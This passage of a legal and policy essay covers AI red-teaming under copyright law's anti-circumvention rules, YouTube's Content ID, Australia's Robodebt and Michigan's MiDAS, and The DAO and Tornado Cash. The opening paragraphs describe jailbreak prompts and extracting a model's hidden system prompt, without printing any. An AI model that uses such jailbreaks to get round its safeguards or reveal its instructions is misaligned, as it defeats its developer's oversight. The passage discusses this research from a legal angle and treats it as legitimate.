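The third was the safeguards that keep a model from producing harmful material. Some are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, some are hidden instructions added to the user's words, and some come from further training of the model. The Register found that none of them works like a lock, because users need no key and an almost unlimited variety of requests will pass. Researchers test these safeguards with jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded so that a model produces what its developer meant it to refuse. The system processes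 such a prompt like any other, so in the Register's view the researcher defeats the safeguard's purpose without disabling it as a technical measure.

NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract a system prompt, the hidden text with which a company instructs its model before a user types anything. NTIA thought that a researcher who gets a model to reveal this text, when the company has trained it not to, has circumvented an access control. Of all the examples, this is the closest to a traditional lock, because it protects an identifiable text. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as the petitioners had described it, was unlikely to fall under the statute.

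The two agencies also interpreted the evidence of harm differently. NTIA believed academics who said that section 1201 discouraged them, and pointed out that breaking a user agreement may have milder consequences than breaking a federal statute, so a researcher might risk the first but not the second. The Register wanted at least one example of a project abandoned because of section 1201, and found none. Such examples are hard to find, because research that nobody dares to start leaves little evidence. But she could point to several published studies in which researchers had jailbroken ChatGPT and other leading chatbots without any apparent legal trouble.

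The cases in which companies did obstruct researchers also supported her. Gelei Deng and colleagues cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got their accounts suspended. Midjourney banned Reid Southen while he and Gary Marcus were investigating whether its image generator reproduced existing works. It then banned the two further accounts he opened to finish the project, and did not refund his subscription fees. Neither company needed section 1201 to do this. An exemption would have protected Southen from a lawsuit, but nobody had threatened one, and Midjourney could still have banned him.

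The Register was right that the main obstacle is the company's control over access to its AI model. The lecturer has the DVD at home, so the studio cannot stop her once the law lets her break the lock. But the AI model runs on the company's computers, and the company can refuse a researcher access without relying on any statute. A law would have to require companies to give researchers access, and the Librarian of Congress has no power to impose that requirement. The Register suggested that Congress might want to act. She also had "significant reservations" about authorising people to use other companies' servers without permission, partly because running a large model costs money.

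She also refused because an exemption might imply that similar acts without one were illegal. The Hacking Policy Council had asked for confirmation that common research methods were lawful, and it largely got that. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* told researchers they had "cause to celebrate", though a court could still read the statute differently. The Register's reading also helps people with worse motives, because it means section 1201 does not punish someone for talking a chatbot out of its safety rules. That person may still lose an account, or break another law by using the answer.

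Companies can offer the missing permission themselves. HackerOne, which pays outside hackers on behalf of companies for reporting security flaws, had supported the petition. In January 2026 it launched a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The framework is meant to cover research on safety and unexpected behaviour as well as ordinary security. Because it is voluntary, it helps least when researchers want to examine an unwilling company.

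Petitions for the next round of exemptions closed on 24 August 2026, and first comments on new exemptions are due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office has sorted the proposals into ten classes. Its overview names only one, which concerns repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. If nobody did, researchers can't get a new exemption through this procedure before about 2030.

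The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Because opponents objected, supporters of that exemption must now argue their case again. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends open-source software, had helped win wider rights to repair these devices. Its *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) describes the whole process as petitioning to "claw back" rights that the Act took away.

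### Programs written to avoid copyright

While studios were locking their discs, other programmers were working against them. Lessig had concentrated on code that regulates people, but the law professor Tim Wu observed in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) that people who dislike a law can also write code to avoid it, much as a company hires a tax lawyer to look for loopholes. For a group with little influence in Congress, this may be cheaper than lobbying.

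Wu's main case was file sharing. Copyright owners had rarely pursued individual listeners. They relied on enforcing the law against intermediaries such as record presses, broadcasters and shops, which were few enough to sue. Napster, the first popular service for swapping songs, was also an intermediary because it kept a central index of who had which song, and the record companies beat it in court in 2001. Later programs such as Gnutella ran searches on users' own computers. This made searches slower and less reliable, but left no central index for a court to shut down. Wu thought these programs also exploited a second weakness in copyright law, that many people saw nothing wrong with copying music at home.

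In 2005 the Supreme Court closed the loophole for companies that distributed file-sharing software and encouraged people to infringe copyright with it. It held that these companies were liable however their software worked, because judges could consider what the companies intended. People kept swapping files through programs that had no company behind them.

Wu's argument also helps explain why YouTube mattered so much to copyright owners. By attracting people who wanted to share video, YouTube put a large intermediary back between them and their viewers. American law protects such a site from damages if it promptly removes infringing material when an owner complains, and does not generally require it to search uploads in advance. YouTube began searching them anyway in 2007, with the system now called Content ID.

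### How YouTube claims a video

Copyright owners supply Content ID with reference copies of their songs, films and programmes. The system reduces each one to a digital fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or pictures, and compares every new upload with the collection. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf and applies a policy the owner chose in advance. The owner can block the video, just gather statistics on who watches it, or leave it up and collect the advertising money, which is the usual choice.

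Few copyright owners may use Content ID. YouTube reported that over 9,000 had access in the second half of 2022, while more than 2.5 million channels had a simpler matching tool and anyone could use a complaint form. Applicants must show that they need Content ID, understand copyright and can manage the system. YouTube has a good reason to be selective. In its first report, on the first half of 2021, it warned that flawed reference files could damage other owners' rights and affect lawful expression. If someone registers a recording that contains a public-domain tune or another person's drum loop, the system may claim thousands of lawful videos. The system puts uncertain claims in a queue, and YouTube expects owners to invest in dealing with such problems.

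An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, and the claimant has 30 days to respond. The claimant can drop the claim or do nothing, in which case it expires. If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal request for removal. A successful removal request puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and three strikes within 90 days can lead to the channel's termination. The uploader can still file a legal counter-notice, which includes a real name and address. YouTube will then restore the video unless the claimant shows within ten working days that it has gone to court.

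So the owner who made the claim is also the first to judge both the dispute and the appeal. A neutral person decides only if somebody sues. Content ID offers more ways to object than a film disc does, but each further step increases the risk for the uploader, who may have to defend a home video against a record company.

### Few disputes and an unknown number of errors

According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, Content ID made 2.5 billion claims that year and handles roughly 99 per cent of all copyright claims on YouTube. Of the 2.2 billion claims in 2024, people made only 0.31 per cent, about 6.9 million, by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of all claims that year, but they disputed 1.13 per cent of the manual ones, more than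 twice the rate for automatic claims. The automatic rate was therefore below about 0.57 per cent, which puts the year's disputes at no more than about 13 million.

In the first half of 2023, 4,828 Content ID users made more than 99 per cent of the copyright complaints on YouTube, an average of over 200,000 each, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Content ID Copyright Claims Increased 25% in a Year*.

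Tubefilter (2021) reported that uploaders disputed 3,698,019 of about 723 million claims (0.5 per cent) in the first half of 2021 and won 2,219,794 of those disputes (60 per cent). In *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, YouTube emphasised how few claims were disputed, especially those made by automatic detection. Barlow's Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed the figures but not the "spin", which it thought YouTube had aimed at the big studios and record labels.

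The low dispute rate isn't good evidence of accuracy, because uploaders have many reasons not to dispute a wrongful claim. Some earn nothing from their videos, so they lose no money when a record company collects the advertising revenue. Others don't know what fair use is, or know but fear a strike. The dispute procedure may deter people the way Lessig's wire fence does.

YouTube's figures are equally consistent with very different error rates. In early 2021, uploaders got 0.3 per cent of all claims released. If all those claims were wrong, and half of the people with wrongful claims had disputed them successfully, the true error rate would have been 0.6 per cent. If only one in ten had done so, it would have been 3 per cent, or about 22 million wrongful claims in six months. The figures also don't show that the other 40 per cent of disputes were unfounded, because in most of them a claimant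 simply refused to back down. To measure the error rate, someone independent would have to check a random sample of claims by hand, including undisputed ones.

A Content ID claim can be legally wrong even when the system has correctly identified a song. The video's maker may have had every right to use it, for instance in a parody. Better fingerprinting would not help, because the mistake is treating a match as an infringement. An AI model that understood the video might be better at spotting parody, but YouTube would still have to decide which mistakes to tolerate, and studios have more lawyers than parodists do to influence that decision.

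### A court sets limits for upload filters

Judges in the European Union have addressed that choice. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for what users upload unless the platforms make "best efforts" to get licences and to keep out works that owners have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the requirement to keep works out, arguing that it would make platforms check what users say before publishing it.

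In Poland v Parliament and Council, decided in April 2022, the Court accepted much of Poland's description. It agreed that a platform receiving a very large number of uploads can in practice comply only by using automatic filters, and that these filters restrict freedom of expression. It still upheld Article 17 because the directive also contains safeguards, which the judges interpreted strictly.

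The most important safeguard protects lawful uploads. Under the directive, cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not keep lawful material offline, and users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism and parody. The Court noted that the directive requires platforms only to make their best efforts against infringement, but they must actually succeed in protecting lawful uploads. A filter that might block lawful speech because it cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with the right to freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be required to block material if they would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that it was unlawful. Owners must supply the information a block is based on, and users who complain are entitled to a prompt decision with human review.

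Lawmakers and judges had thus told programmers that a filter should let doubtful videos go up, and that the copyright owner can complain afterwards. In the United States, by contrast, an uploader whose video Content ID has blocked has to object while it is offline. The Court did not say how many mistakes are too many, though no filter can avoid them altogether. It examined the directive and did not test Content ID or any other program.

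Germany had already tried to give programmers a more exact rule. Its 2021 law on platforms presumes that certain small uses are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of a film or song, if the upload combines them with other material, uses less than half of the original work and earns little or nothing. A platform must normally leave such a video up until it has dealt with the owner's complaint. Fifteen seconds is a crude test of fair quotation, just as 11 miles an hour is a crude allowance for speeding drivers, but a program can apply it. Because the number is in a statute, Germans can also read it and ask their representatives to change it.

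## Welfare debts and fraud findings issued by computer in Australia and Michigan

A wrong Content ID claim usually costs an uploader some advertising revenue. Governments have given software similar power over people who have much less money and cannot switch to a competing welfare agency. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients under a program that critics named Robodebt. In Michigan, from 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud.

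### How an average became a debt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who loses a job can get help soon afterwards, however well the job paid. The Australian Taxation Office's figures, which came from employers, were less detailed and often covered a whole year. Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, explained that the department divided these figures evenly across the fortnights they covered and compared the results with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why or accept a debt.

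Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit later helped to end the scheme, had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then become a student, according to testimony that Austaxpolicy quotes. To illustrate the effect of averaging with invented figures, suppose a student in her position earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from July to December and nothing from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those last six months and receives a student payment of A$500 a fortnight. The payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400.

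The tax office has a total of A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and counts her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she reported no earnings. On that income her payment should have been A$300 lower each fortnight, so she appears to owe A$3,900 over 13 fortnights. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department routinely added, brings the debt to A$4,290, though she actually owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefits then.

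The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many recipients had casual or intermittent jobs, which is often why they needed benefits.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers had previously used the tax figures only as a reason to investigate further. They examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies, and asked employers for details when the recipient could not resolve the discrepancy. Under Robodebt, the department listed 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files officers had once reviewed in a year.

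Beach put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts. The law professor Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

### How the burden of proof moved

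Before recovering a benefit, the department was supposed to satisfy itself that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight. Joel Townsend, a lawyer who has written on the scheme, told the Australian legal magazine LSJ that averaging annual income cannot establish this. Robodebt treated the average as enough unless the recipient disproved it. In practice, people had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since gone out of business.

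Many people never knew that they had anything to prove. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. A truthful reply could also harm the people who gave it, because the letter asked them to confirm their employer and annual earnings without warning them that the program would then average the figure. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 76 per cent of the people in the online scheme.

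A program needs an instruction for what to do when information is missing. A compliance officer could telephone the employer, but that takes staff time, and most of the expected savings depended on using fewer staff. Automation did not force the designers to put the burden on recipients, since they could just as easily have programmed the system to raise no debt when someone did not reply. But it made their choice of default much more important. If 60 in every 100 people fail to reply, as the pilots suggested, most cases are decided by the default rather than by evidence.

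### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave the first legal warning in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. A briefing in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved it as part of a package intended to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

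After the online system expanded in September 2016, newspapers published many accounts of plainly wrong debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry. Officials gave him new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort, and a false explanation of why it contradicted the 2014 advice. His April 2017 report accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information available, and ministers cited it for years.

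Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases but neither appealed against the rulings nor applied their reasoning to anyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version.

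Two women then went to the Federal Court, where the department could not keep the dispute out of public view. Their cases led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. It soon settled the case of one of the women, Amato, and the court declared her debt unlawful.

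Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for the welfare agency in 2023, quoted the royal commission's estimate that the scheme had a net cost to the government of about A$565 million.

A class action had begun on the day of the government's announcement, and in 2021 it produced a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. The royal commission later uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was, which allowed the lawyers to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, so the average payment will be at most about A$3,500 after a company that financed part of the litigation takes its A$35 million commission.

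Claimants who repaid money on a false debt can receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything more. Those who want compensation for a psychiatric illness, for instance, must produce evidence. One claimant objected that Robodebt's victims had often been too poor at the time to see a doctor or keep records. Beach still thought the arrangement was fair, because the fund was limited and people's losses varied widely.

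### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, went into service in October 2013. It compared unemployment claims with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If claimants missed the ten-day deadline or chose certain answers, the system could issue a fraud finding without any official reading the file.

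Some discrepancies came from a method much like Robodebt's. The claimants in a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v SAS Analytics, called it income spreading, and an appeals court summarised their allegations in 2019. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the remaining eight. Spread over all thirteen weeks, her earnings average $500 a week, so all eight reports look false. Robodebt treated a similar mismatch as evidence of a debt, while MiDAS could treat it as evidence of fraud.

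Fraud is a much bigger inference because it requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of intent. A claimant who had supposedly received $2,000 too much could owe a further $8,000 as a penalty, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. It sent many notices to online accounts that claimants had stopped using once they found work, so some first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money.

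Under pressure from lawsuits and members of Congress, the agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in 2015 and began rechecking old ones. It first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and reversed 93 per cent. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 such findings and put the error rate at 85 per cent. The rate was 44 per cent among another 22,589 cases, in which an employee had played some part. Together these figures imply about 44,000 wrongful accusations.

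This is better evidence than a count of appeals, which, like a count of YouTube disputes, leaves out everyone who never objects. An error here means that the agency withdrew its finding of fraud, and some of these claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The lower rate in the second group does not show how much human review helped, because the agency may have sent its staff different kinds of cases. But 44 per cent is a terrible error rate for accusations of dishonesty, and it suggests that human review is a weak safeguard if the employee starts from a case the computer has flagged.

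In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to further reviews and limits on automatic findings. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sought compensation in the state courts, arguing that the agency had taken their money without due process (proper notice and a fair chance to answer). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages directly under the state constitution. Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024, more than eight years after the agency had stopped the practice.

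### Who made the rules

The American law professor Danielle Citron had described this danger in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before they adopt it. They must also give people notice and a hearing before taking something from them. Citron argued that automated systems blur the line between making rules and deciding individual cases, and so escape the safeguards on both. A programmer who translates a policy into code has to interpret it, and a mistaken interpretation in effect becomes a new rule for everyone, without publication or public comment. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

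MiDAS closely fits Citron's account. Michigan's legislature had penalised intentional deception, but the software required only a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire for a fraud finding, a rule no legislature had voted for. It is less clear whether the contractors' programmers chose that rule or agency managers asked for it, but Citron's complaint about procedure holds either way.

Robodebt supports her argument about procedure but not the one about programmers. Compliance officials proposed averaging, and Cabinet approved the scheme. The programmers also made mistakes. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But the central error was averaging, which was in the policy the programmers received. Parliament never debated that policy. The royal commission pointed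 out that making averaging lawful would have required retrospectively changing the terms on which people had received benefits, and that both Parliament and the public would have opposed this. The officials avoided that opposition by leaving averaging out of the proposal that Cabinet approved.

Two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, had made a related claim in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They studied how Dutch agencies handled student grants and traffic fines. They concluded that computers had taken these decisions away from front-line officials, and that discretion had moved to the people who design the systems, including lawyers and policy staff as well as programmers. Their claim builds on an older idea in political science, that clerks, teachers and police officers make policy in practice when they decide whom to believe and when to be lenient.

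Australia's compliance officers lost their discretion. Previously, they could see that a file belonged to a student with a summer job and phone her employer. When the online system broke down, the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, but managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

The designers gained the power to choose the general rule, a change that Bovens and Zouridis describe well, but nobody kept the compliance officer's power to notice that the rule did not suit a particular person. An officer could decide that averaging was unfair to one student, while a designer can decide only how the program will treat everyone whose records look alike. In the tax office's annual figures, a student who worked for six months can look the same as someone who worked part-time all year. Losing the officer's judgment harmed recipients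 more than the designers' new power did.

### The case against blaming the software

Many people who have studied Robodebt think the computer deserves little of the blame. Paul Henman, an Australian social scientist, titled a 2025 article *Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure*. Carney thinks it is a stretch even to call the scheme automated decision-making, because the department mostly took an old data-matching process and removed the people who checked it. The Australian Public Service Commission blamed "a relatively small number of public servants" who made poor decisions and lacked the courage to question assumptions. Its taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

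The most detailed evidence for this view is in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 by assuring them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be prosecuted on these findings, because a criminal court could not consider their key admissions as evidence.

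The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison. The royal commission had criticised him for not asking why the advice about legislation had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought a minister with 51 budget proposals to present could reasonably rely on his department's assurance. It attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable and to his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. It thought that if anyone had obtained competent independent legal advice beforehand, Cabinet would very probably have approved the scheme only with new legislation, or not at all.

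In 2015, before Robodebt's online system was ready, employees applied the same unlawful rule by hand, relying on the tax office's figures when a recipient did not respond.

The department could not have reached so many people so cheaply without automation. When officers had to investigate each discrepancy, the department could afford to pursue only the files most likely to show a real overpayment. Automation made it worthwhile to pursue weak cases too, and to go back several years. It also hid the mistake from recipients. They were best placed to find it because they knew exactly what they had earned, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. The officials' dishonesty explains why the scheme survived so many warnings, but not why the department issued hundreds of thousands of wrong debts.

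The argument about bad officials is also weaker for Michigan. The legislature had written a lawful rule against fraud, and the system failed to apply it. Officials were slow to respond, but honest officials could have bought the same software and relied on it.

Carney tests the argument by imagining a future scheme that is identical to Robodebt but legal. Individual appeals had not stopped Robodebt, the Ombudsman had missed the legal problem, and parliamentary committees had lacked the expertise to find it. Only the courts stopped it, on a point of law, and they could not have done so if Parliament had authorised averaging. Under the imagined scheme, even with honest officials and careful legal advice, the student who worked for half the year would still receive a bill based on earnings she never had.

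### Designing decisions that people can contest

Citron proposes that before an agency uses a system, it should publish the rules in the code, let the public comment on them, and test the software on hypothetical cases devised by independent experts. Robodebt would have failed a test case involving a student who had worked from July to December. Once in use, the system should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision and send people notices that explain the result. Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they have relied on the computer. Citron would also not automate decisions that call for judgment, and a finding of intentional fraud clearly calls for it.

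Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, wants these protections built into the design. In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) and related work, she calls this legal protection by design and distinguishes it from using technology simply to make people comply. She requires that people have a democratic say in the rules built into technology that governs them, that they can resist those rules, and that they can contest them in court. Robodebt failed the first requirement because Cabinet did not get an honest description of the scheme. Recipients had a formal right to contest a debt, but few could do so effectively without knowing how the department had calculated it.

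In *Digisprudence* (2022), Laurence Diver turns similar principles into requirements for the people who write code. He compares bad code to an extreme legalism in which people must follow rules without thinking about them, and thinks code can be worse because it takes effect immediately. He argues that a legitimate program should let users see where its rules came from, what they are for and how they operate. It should also give users choices, allow for oversight, build in delay where necessary and let people contest its decisions. Delay would have been especially valuable in Michigan, where a pause until the agency had reached the claimant could have stopped it from taking a tax refund.

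The cost of these requirements is a real objection to them, since both agencies had automated partly to save money. A department that must wait for people to answer, and investigate when they do not, will recover less money and miss some genuine overpayments. It could still automate the search for discrepancies, as Australia had done for years before Robodebt, but it would lose the savings from treating a failure to answer as proof of debt or fraud.

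A "dispute" button alone would not satisfy Hildebrandt or Diver either. From the beginning, Robodebt let recipients correct the tax office's figures, and its defenders used this to argue that the scheme was fair. But this was little help to people who had not received the letter or no longer had their payslips. Successful appeals helped only the people who brought them. Challenges can improve a rule only if somebody checks whether an error in one case affects others, and has the power to stop the system during that check.

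The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could inspect. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical accuracy, and that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare rulings. Carney finds that people again have adequate ways to challenge decisions about them, but that the law still does too little about faults affecting everyone, and that the workings of a new scheme could remain secret. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that a member of the Australian parliament proposed a private member's bill in September 2026 to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

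## Smart contracts: The DAO and Tornado Cash

Australia's officials could have switched off Robodebt at any time, and lawsuits eventually pushed them to do so. Some programmers have used smart contracts to try to build systems that nobody can switch off. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly with no one in charge. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts in the 1990s. He called the vending machine a primitive ancestor, because it sells to anyone with the right coins without its owner having to approve the sale.

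### How a smart contract runs

Most of the well-known disputes have arisen on Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015 and has its own currency, ether. Suppose a father wants to lock away 10 ether until his daughter turns eighteen. He writes a short program that pays her on request, but only after that birthday, and sends it to the network. The network stores the program at a new address, and he transfers the 10 ether there.

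When the daughter wants the money, she sends the program a request, signed with a number only she knows, and adds a small fee. A computer on the network takes her request from the queue and puts it into the next block, which is a batch of transactions. A new block joins the record about every twelve seconds. The other computers that check the record all run the father's program on her request. If she is old enough, they move 10 ether from the program's balance to hers. If not, the request fails and she loses only the fee.

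The father cannot change the terms later. If he edits the program on his own computer, his results stop matching everyone else's and the other computers reject them. He also cannot make an exception if his daughter needs the money for an operation at seventeen, unless he wrote that exception into the program beforehand. Grimmelmann listed plasticity as one of the ways software differs from walls, but a contract like this can be changed only until its author releases it.

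Many programmers avoid that risk by including a function that lets a named person pause the contract, or by having users deal with a front program that passes requests to a second one, which the owner can replace. A contract is immutable, meaning nobody can alter it, only if its author leaves out such powers or gives them up. Even then, the people who run the network could together adopt new software that treats the contract differently. Ethereum's users faced that decision within a year of its launch.

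### A fund whose terms were its code

In May 2016 more than 11,000 people contributed over $150 million to The DAO, an investment fund without managers, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*. Members would vote on which projects to support, and smart contracts would pay out the money. The name stands for decentralised autonomous organisation, a concept that Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, had described in 2013. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* quotes his definition, in which members can both spend the organisation's money and "modify its code". The notes accompanying The DAO's code used the phrase "immutably programmed in the Blockchain".

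Contributors to The DAO agreed that its code set the fund's terms. The website explained the fund in English, but the code prevailed wherever the two conflicted. When Colorado's programmers encoded benefit rules wrongly, anyone could find the mistake by comparing the code with the statute. The DAO's members had agreed to have no separate standard for checking whether the code was wrong.

Members who wanted to leave could move their share into a new offshoot fund. In simplified form, the program looked up the member's balance, paid out that amount and then set the balance to zero. This order was the flaw, because an Ethereum address can belong to a program instead of a person, and a program that receives a payment can respond immediately, before its balance is set to zero.

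On 17 June 2016 someone used a program that responded to each payment from The DAO by requesting another. The DAO's code didn't update a member's balance until the last step of a request, after paying, so each new request was paid from the same balance. A member with 100 ether could collect it thirty times, receiving 3,000, before the code recorded any withdrawal. The DAO's programmers could have prevented this by having the code set the balance to zero before paying.

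The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. This was nearly a third of the fund's holdings, which DAO Wiki put at about 11.7 million ether. Programmers had written publicly about this type of error earlier that month, and one of The DAO's creators had replied that no money was at risk. Open code lets experts check a rule, as Lessig wanted, but the most careful reader may be someone hoping to exploit it.

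### Theft or a permitted withdrawal

The next day an anonymous letter appeared, supposedly from the attacker, though nobody authenticated it. The writer called the money a legitimate reward under The DAO's terms and threatened to sue anyone who tried to take it back. If the code contained all the terms, and the code paid out, it is hard to say which term the attacker had broken. Most members still called it theft. They had paid into a fund meant to back projects, and nobody reading its description would have expected that one member could take everyone else's money.

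Hinkes (2021), in *The Limits of Code Deference*, asks whether people who use a venture like The DAO can be made to accept whatever its code produces and never go to court. The DAO's terms alone cannot settle that, because a judge would first have to decide whether the members had really agreed to give up their legal remedies and whether the law lets them. Both are ordinary questions of contract law.

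A group of volunteers then used the same flaw to drain most of the remaining ether, intending to return it. The program processed their withdrawals exactly as it had processed the attacker's, because its code did not account for the intention that distinguished the rescue from the theft.

### The vote and the fork

The offshoot fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, and Ethereum's developers used the time to look for a remedy. They first proposed that block producers refuse any transaction that moved the ether, but researchers found that attackers could use such a filter to clog the network.

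The alternative was a hard fork, a software change after which computers running the old version and the new one no longer agree on the record. The new version would make one exception to Ethereum's rules by moving The DAO's ether, including the attacker's share, to a contract from which members could reclaim their contributions.

Opponents replied that Ethereum existed so that nobody could change the record. If investors could get it changed once, they argued, a government might ask for the same next time. Supporters of the change thought it absurd to let a thief keep more than 4 per cent of all the ether in existence because of a programming error.

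In mid-July an online poll weighted each vote by how much ether the voter held. Owners of about 4.5 million of the roughly 82 million ether took part, a turnout of 5.5 per cent. About 87 per cent of the weighted vote was in favour, and a quarter of that came from a single address. The supporters therefore owned less than 5 per cent of all ether.

The poll was not binding, since the outcome depended on which software people ran. But the developers of the most popular program made the fork its default setting, so anyone who updated without choosing a setting supported the change. The fork took effect on 20 July 2016, and most of the network adopted it. Some opponents kept using the old record, in which the attacker still had the money, and called it Ethereum Classic. They adopted "code is law" as a principle, although Lessig had meant it as a warning.

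This is probably the best example of Thierer's claim that people can escape from code. The dissenters kept a full copy of the record and the same number of coins, whereas a player who leaves an online game loses friends and property. But a coin is worth only what other people will pay for it, and most traders and developers stayed with the new version.

People who lost access to their ether later got no such help. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that many digital wallets shared, which froze more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a change to Ethereum's software to release it, and the community refused. There were respectable reasons to treat the cases differently, such as Ethereum's greater age and the fear that exceptions would become a habit. But The DAO had thousands of members, including many of the people who ran Ethereum, and no procedure required anyone to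 explain why one group deserved an exception and the other did not.

The DAO's tokens came with a disclaimer that they were not equity in any company and were only for use under the code's terms. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments in the United States, concluded that the tokens were securities under federal law anyway, because buyers had pooled their money and expected to profit from other people's work. It did not bring charges.

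### A program on the sanctions list

Ethereum's users reversed The DAO's losses because enough of them wanted to. With Tornado Cash, a government tried to stop a program that many of its users wanted to keep.

Every Ethereum transaction is public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what that person owns and spends. Tornado Cash hides the connection between two addresses. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, from a new address, she submits a mathematical proof that she holds one of the pool's codes, without revealing which. The program checks the proof and pays out the same amount. An observer can see all the deposits and withdrawals but cannot match them. This helps both people donating to unpopular causes and thieves hiding stolen funds. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the core contracts.

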